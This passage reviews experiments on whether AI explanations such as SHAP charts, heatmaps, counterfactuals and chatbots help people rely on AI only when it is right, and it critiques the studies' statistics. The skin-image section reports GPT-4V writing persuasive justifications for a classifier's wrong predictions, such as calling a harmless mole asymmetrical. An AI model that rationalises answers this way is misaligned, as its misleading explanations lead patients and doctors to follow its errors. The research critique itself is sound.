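Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient list, preferred the list and found it more helpful, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors when using it. A company that used a questionnaire to choose between the two would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance. The ratings were misleading about how people handled errors, not about their overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly.

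Trust and accuracy were both higher with explanations than without them in a comparison by Buçinca and colleagues. Average trust was 3.56 with explanations and 3.17 without, and accuracy was 74% and 68%. Trust ratings can therefore agree with performance, but researchers need to measure both to know whether they do.

The type of task mattered too. In another experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, the reverse of the result in the table. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, which they can skip if they only have to judge a meal. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

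Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. With only 11 people, the result could easily be chance, but the idea is plausible. If it is right, think-aloud studies with doctors may overstate how carefully they would read a SHAP chart on a busy ward.

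### Many answers from a few people

The six-point gain in accuracy from explanations is less certain than the published p-value of 0.02 suggests. Judging from the reported statistics, the researchers seem to have treated 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people who each judged 24 meals. Someone who knows a lot about food will tend to judge many of the meals correctly, so 24 answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of 24 people.

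Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. The 2,016 answers would then be equivalent to about 938 independent ones, and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. The true correlation is unknown, so the gain may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The difference in how many errors people caught does not have this problem, because the researchers compared each of the 65 participants' results across the two explanations.

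Expert studies are especially prone to this mistake, since it is easier to show a radiologist more images than to find another radiologist. If ten radiologists each judge 100 images, they give 1,000 answers. With the same correlation of 0.05, those answers carry only as much information as about 168 independent answers when researchers compare separate groups of radiologists. More images make the estimate for each radiologist more precise, but they can't show how radiologists in general differ. A study can also use too few images. In the factory experiment, for example, the finding about wrong outputs depended on only about five circuit boards.

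### What small interview studies are good for

Qualitative researchers usually want to find the range of ways in which people understand something, so statistical power is the wrong standard for their small samples. They judge a sample by whether it is varied enough and whether further interviews still produce new ideas. When new ideas stop appearing, researchers say they have reached saturation.

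Simple arithmetic supports this approach. If a share p of cardiologists would misread a chart in a certain way, and interviewers speak to n of them at random, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A misreading that affects 20% of cardiologists has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 12 interviews, and a 67% chance in five. One that affects 5% has only a 46% chance of appearing in 12. A dozen participants are therefore enough to find most common problems, provided that the interviewer gives them a chance to emerge, but not to rule out a rare, serious one.

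A small study can support claims that something happens and explanations of why it happens. When a cardiologist with 25 years' experience says they don't know what a SHAP value is, designers learn that they can't assume users have this knowledge. They can add a short explanation without knowing exactly what percentage of cardiologists share the problem. Interviews can also reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. In Taiwan, a nursing manager told Shia and colleagues that SHAP explanations helped to answer complaints about unfair shifts, a use that a questionnaire about trust would probably have missed.

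The same defence doesn't cover claims that most clinicians prefer SHAP, that it raises their trust, or that it improves their decisions. Those claims have to meet the standards for measuring proportions and effects. Peters and Carman found that 150 of the 220 papers they reviewed stated conclusions about users or people in general, and 127 of those 150 didn't justify their sample size. Their test was strict, since they counted a paper for one sweeping sentence even if the rest was careful, but a sweeping sentence in an abstract is often the only part of a paper that others repeat.

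Qualitative studies have their own standards, which many don't follow. None of the 27 qualitative papers in Peters and Carman's review explained why its sample was large enough. Shia and colleagues did better in their interviews than in their survey. They chose nurses from all eight departments, including some who didn't use SHAP, and looked for cases that contradicted their emerging conclusions. They reached saturation at the 26th of 32 interviews, after three in a row had produced nothing new, so they had probably heard most of what staff at that hospital would say in answer to those questions. Interviewing staff elsewhere or asking different questions might have brought up other points.

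### Joining interviews to a controlled test

A sound study would use interviews to decide what to test, and then an experiment to test it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a SHAP chart helps cardiologists use a model that predicts heart failure. Someone outside the development team could begin by interviewing 12 to 15 cardiologists with varied experience. The cardiologists would see right and wrong predictions, without being told which were which, and explain the chart in their own words. The designers could use their mistakes to decide what to fix and to write questions for a later test of understanding.

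The researchers would then randomly assign a new group of cardiologists to see the prediction either alone or with the chart. Both groups would get the same information about the model's accuracy and judge the same patients. The model would have to be wrong about enough of these patients to measure over-reliance. A third group could see a chart with irrelevant features, as the fraud analysts did, to test whether the chart's content matters.

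The researchers would mainly count correct decisions, separately for cases where the model's prediction was right and where it was wrong. Both groups would also answer the same neutral questions about trust. The researchers could then see whether the chart raised trust, whether it improved decisions, and whether people who trusted the model more also used it better. Asking participants what the bars mean would help show whether they misread the chart or understood it but could not use it.

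To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the study would need about 128 cardiologists. Recruiting that many would be difficult but possible, since several of the X-ray experiments had more than 100 physicians. If the hospital could recruit only about 34, each could judge some patients with the chart and others without it, in random order. The analysis should account for differences between doctors and between patients, for example with a mixed-effects model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends reporting the number of people in each group, how the researchers recruited and paid them, exactly what each group saw, and the statistical tests used.

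After the cardiologists have made their decisions, the researchers could re-interview some who followed a wrong prediction and some who rejected it. The first group could explain what convinced them, and the second what made them suspicious. These interviews should not come earlier, because talking about the chart might change how people use it.

A team with access to only five clinicians can't run this experiment, but it could still learn more than an average questionnaire score would show. It could include both right and wrong predictions, ask each clinician what the longest bar means before asking whether they like the chart, and publish each clinician's answers separately. If three of the five misinterpret the bar, the team has found a problem worth fixing before it asks anyone about trust.

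## What helps users trust an AI only when it is right?

The most promising way to help people rely on an AI only when it is right is to make its answers easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may also reduce over-reliance, though they tend to dislike it. Chatbots and fluent written explanations have done worse, because people who used them often followed the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and only some used SHAP or Grad-CAM.

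### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designs that stop people from accepting advice without thinking. In an online experiment, 199 people tried to lower the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose a replacement before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

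The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't, though those who don't may need it more.

The experiment didn't involve SHAP, heatmaps or domain experts. Radiologists might accept such a design more readily than people planning meals, since they can read a scan without help. But reading the scan unaided first takes time, and a hospital may have bought the AI to save time.

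Asking users to decide before they see the AI's advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In the 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues, every participant judged each application before seeing the advice. When the advice differed from their own judgement, participants who could explore explanations, including SHAP, switched to the AI's answer 57% to 58% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw only the advice. No group saw the advice from the start, so over-reliance might have been worse if participants had not judged first.

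*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, compared the two orders directly in a larger experiment. The participants were 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. The researchers randomly assigned them either to answer alone and then again with the AI's advice, or to answer with the advice and then reconsider after it was removed.

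Final accuracy was almost the same whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's advice, differing by 0.5 percentage points among the public (p = 0.65) and 2 points among the physicians (p = 0.57). The argument for asking people to decide first therefore depends on a different measure, the share of "deferential" participants, whom Xu and colleagues defined as those who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Showing the advice first raised this share by an average of 8.4 points among the public, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it rose by 19 points.

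This measure works poorly for the physicians, who had to name the disease themselves. Without AI, their first suggestion was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance of getting two photographs wrong, and would then count as deferential if the AI had also been wrong about both. Each member of the public saw only two wrong predictions, so one lucky guess could change how the researchers classified that person.

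The 2025 version of the paper states that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the journal version, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. This more cautious wording fits the results better. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests asking users for a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities. This is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

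### Making answers easy to check

People may accept an AI's wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five and each mistake costs the user $1. A check that always catches the mistake saves an average of 20 cents per case, so it is worth doing only if the user values the time and effort it takes at less than that. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing that time and effort.

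Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 people in total, participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted path through the maze. A wrong path had to cross a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the highlighted line, which was much easier than solving the maze.

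This kind of explanation reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. It made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could easily solve it themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations in some earlier experiments had no effect because they didn't make checking much easier.

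*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. It also argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy, which would limit what a better attribution method could achieve.

The argument fits most of the evidence on SHAP and heatmaps. A SHAP chart can correctly show that a blood value added 20 points to a patient's predicted risk, but a cardiologist can't use it to check whether the risk is 83% or 40%. By contrast, the factory workers who compared a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless circuit board could check in seconds whether the AI was right.

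This argument may also explain why heatmaps reduced false alarms among the 113 radiologists without helping them find more lesions. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot, but if the AI reports a clear lung, they still have to search the whole image.

However, an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't verify an answer. The law students who learned that a bail model used race had good reason to reject it, although they couldn't check whether any particular defendant would reoffend. Fok and Weld allow for something like this by judging reliance on two separate standards, whether the AI turned out to be right in the case at hand and whether relying on it was the best strategy given what the person knew. A SHAP chart that shows doctors which patients a model handles badly could improve their strategy even if it never verifies a prediction. Fok and Weld's argument is therefore stronger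 for single decisions than for judging a model as a whole.

The maze result is encouraging, but anyone can recognise a correct solution to a maze on sight, which is not true of most medical decisions. Designers who want to apply the result to experts should first ask what would let those experts check the AI's answer. A heatmap might come with a normal scan or the patient's previous scan for comparison. A SHAP chart might link to the original laboratory result, which would at least reveal a typing error in an important value.

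### Ranges instead of single counterfactuals

Researchers have also tried replacing feature-importance charts with counterfactuals, which show what would change a prediction. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP scores with two kinds of counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one altered case, such as a house with a slightly smaller living area that the model would value at €50,000 less. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature.

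The researchers recruited 236 people on an online work platform and randomly assigned them to SHAP, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. In the first 20 trials, participants saw a Dutch house's details, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated its price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. SHAP and point counterfactuals also seemed to help a little, but those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.16 and p = 0.08).

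In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the model's estimates, and none of the explanations improved their predictions. In the last 30, they chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. Better estimates increased their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, while the SHAP and point groups did not. When the researchers hid three of the ten house features, the groups no longer differed significantly.

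The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another in the study by Röber and colleagues, so their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior is too strong. One group can differ significantly from a control group while another just fails to, even if the two are nearly the same.

The experiment also measured how often participants relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it at the right times. Participants generally made larger errors when they trusted themselves, so choosing the AI more often was probably wise. But they chose without seeing its prediction or an explanation for that house, so their choice reflected their general opinion of the AI and not an ability to spot its mistakes. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to find out whether the extra trust was justified.

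Ranges could still suit clinicians, who already use normal ranges for blood tests. Some German heart specialists complained that point counterfactuals had too many digits. A range would avoid that false precision, but it would not show doctors which values to treat.

### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation that only supports the AI's answer gives people no reason to doubt it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether adding arguments against the answer would help. They showed 125 high-school graduates a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a university entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

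One group of 25 people saw only the model's answer. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answer with one type of explanation: an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's "reasoning trace" (the text it produced before answering), or a summary of that trace.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
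|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it, but in their results it was highest when people saw no explanation. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers but also many more right ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong.

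False trust was lowest with two-sided arguments, and participants who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. Reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided arguments did. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with reasoning traces and 20.8 points with two-sided arguments, compared with 6.2 points for the answer alone. Palod and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that only two-sided arguments improved this ability, though participants were more sceptical with two-sided arguments than with reasoning traces.

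Even the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% may be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which makes the drop roughly one standard error. Participants rated the one-sided arguments highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown how the first model reached its answer.

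The red and blue bars in a SHAP chart show what raised and lowered the model's output. They may make the chart look like a two-sided argument, but they don't give reasons to think the output is wrong. A chart for a mistaken prediction can have several bars pointing each way and still omit that the patient had just received a drug that distorts the test. A doctor would need another person or system to point that out. Grad-CAM offers even less, because it leaves out evidence against the prediction.

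### Talking to the AI about its explanations

A chat might help people who can't read a SHAP chart, since they could ask about whatever they don't understand. To test this, He and colleagues gave some participants in their loan study a chatbot instead of the dashboard, with the same five explanations, including SHAP. One version followed a script, and another used a language model that could answer questions users asked in their own words. A third followed a script but also asked users to compare the AI's explanations with the three features they had considered most important.

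| | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that compared features | 85% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model chatbot | 89% | 63% | 62 min |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although people using the language model chatbot took almost three times as long as those given the advice alone. Comparing features was meant to make people think more critically, but it did not clearly help either.

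He and colleagues report that the chatbots improved trust and understanding only to a limited extent over the dashboard, and that people who trusted the AI more also tended to rely on it more. They suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants who used the language model chatbot said they had based their decisions on features that matched SHAP's ranking less well than those reported by the other groups with explanations. They followed the AI just as often, but apparently for reasons that had less to do with how it worked, which supports the suspicion.

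The participants were not loan officers, and over three quarters of them had no background in machine learning. An experienced loan officer might ask better questions and notice evasive answers. But fluent text can also sway experts. Adding a written clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart made clinicians stick more closely to advice on ordering blood, though the study did not check whether that advice was right.

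### Written explanations of skin images

Xu and colleagues included wrong AI advice in their skin experiment, for which they collected data in 2024. Members of the public decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about ten of each person's 12 photographs. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could analyse images.

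The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to list reasons for that prediction. Its explanations therefore justified the prediction without describing what the classifier had computed. In one case, GPT-4V described a harmless mole as asymmetrical, a typical sign of melanoma, because the classifier had wrongly classified it as melanoma.

With the AI's help, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of help:

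| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did more harm than the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy was still highest with written explanations because the AI was usually right, but the overall differences between the four types were not statistically significant. If people behaved the same way with a worse AI, it would have to be right more than about 58% of the time for written explanations to beat the prediction alone.

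Compared with the prediction alone, Grad-CAM improved results by less than one point when the AI was right and worsened them by less than one point when it was wrong. This agrees with the experiments in which heatmaps made little difference to experts. The prediction alone was also hard to improve on because it came with a confidence score, which had helped people more than heatmaps in Labarta and colleagues' test with everyday photographs.

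Almost all of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The AI therefore reduced needless worry but did not help people find more cancers, and missing a cancer is the more dangerous mistake.

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Most photographs showed one of four inflammatory diseases or cancers of the skin. With the AI's help, their first suggestion was right in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%. The gain was 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with written explanations, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Grad-CAM and written explanations significantly increased the physicians' confidence, whereas the prediction alone did not, even though it led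 to the largest gain in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, but this is weak evidence of resilience. Someone who is right about only one photograph in nine can't become much less accurate. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have relied on the AI too much without any change in accuracy.

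The same task with 320 medical students somewhat supported the claim, since more of the students were deferential. But students who know less would count as deferential more often even if they ignored the AI. A better test would use photographs that physicians can usually diagnose without the AI, so that a wrong prediction could noticeably lower their accuracy.

The physicians' bigger problem may have been relying on the AI too little. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they would have done far better by putting its diagnosis first every time. The share of cases with the right answer anywhere in their list rose from 16.1% to about 60%, which suggests that they often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. None of the explanations led them to use the AI's correct answers more than the prediction alone did.

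Written explanations may have helped physicians in one way. Confidence and accuracy were more closely correlated among physicians who read them (0.49) than among those working without AI (0.08). The published statistics suggest that the higher correlation comes from only about 26 people and compares physicians with one another. If so, it means that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but it doesn't show that each physician knew which of their own diagnoses to doubt.
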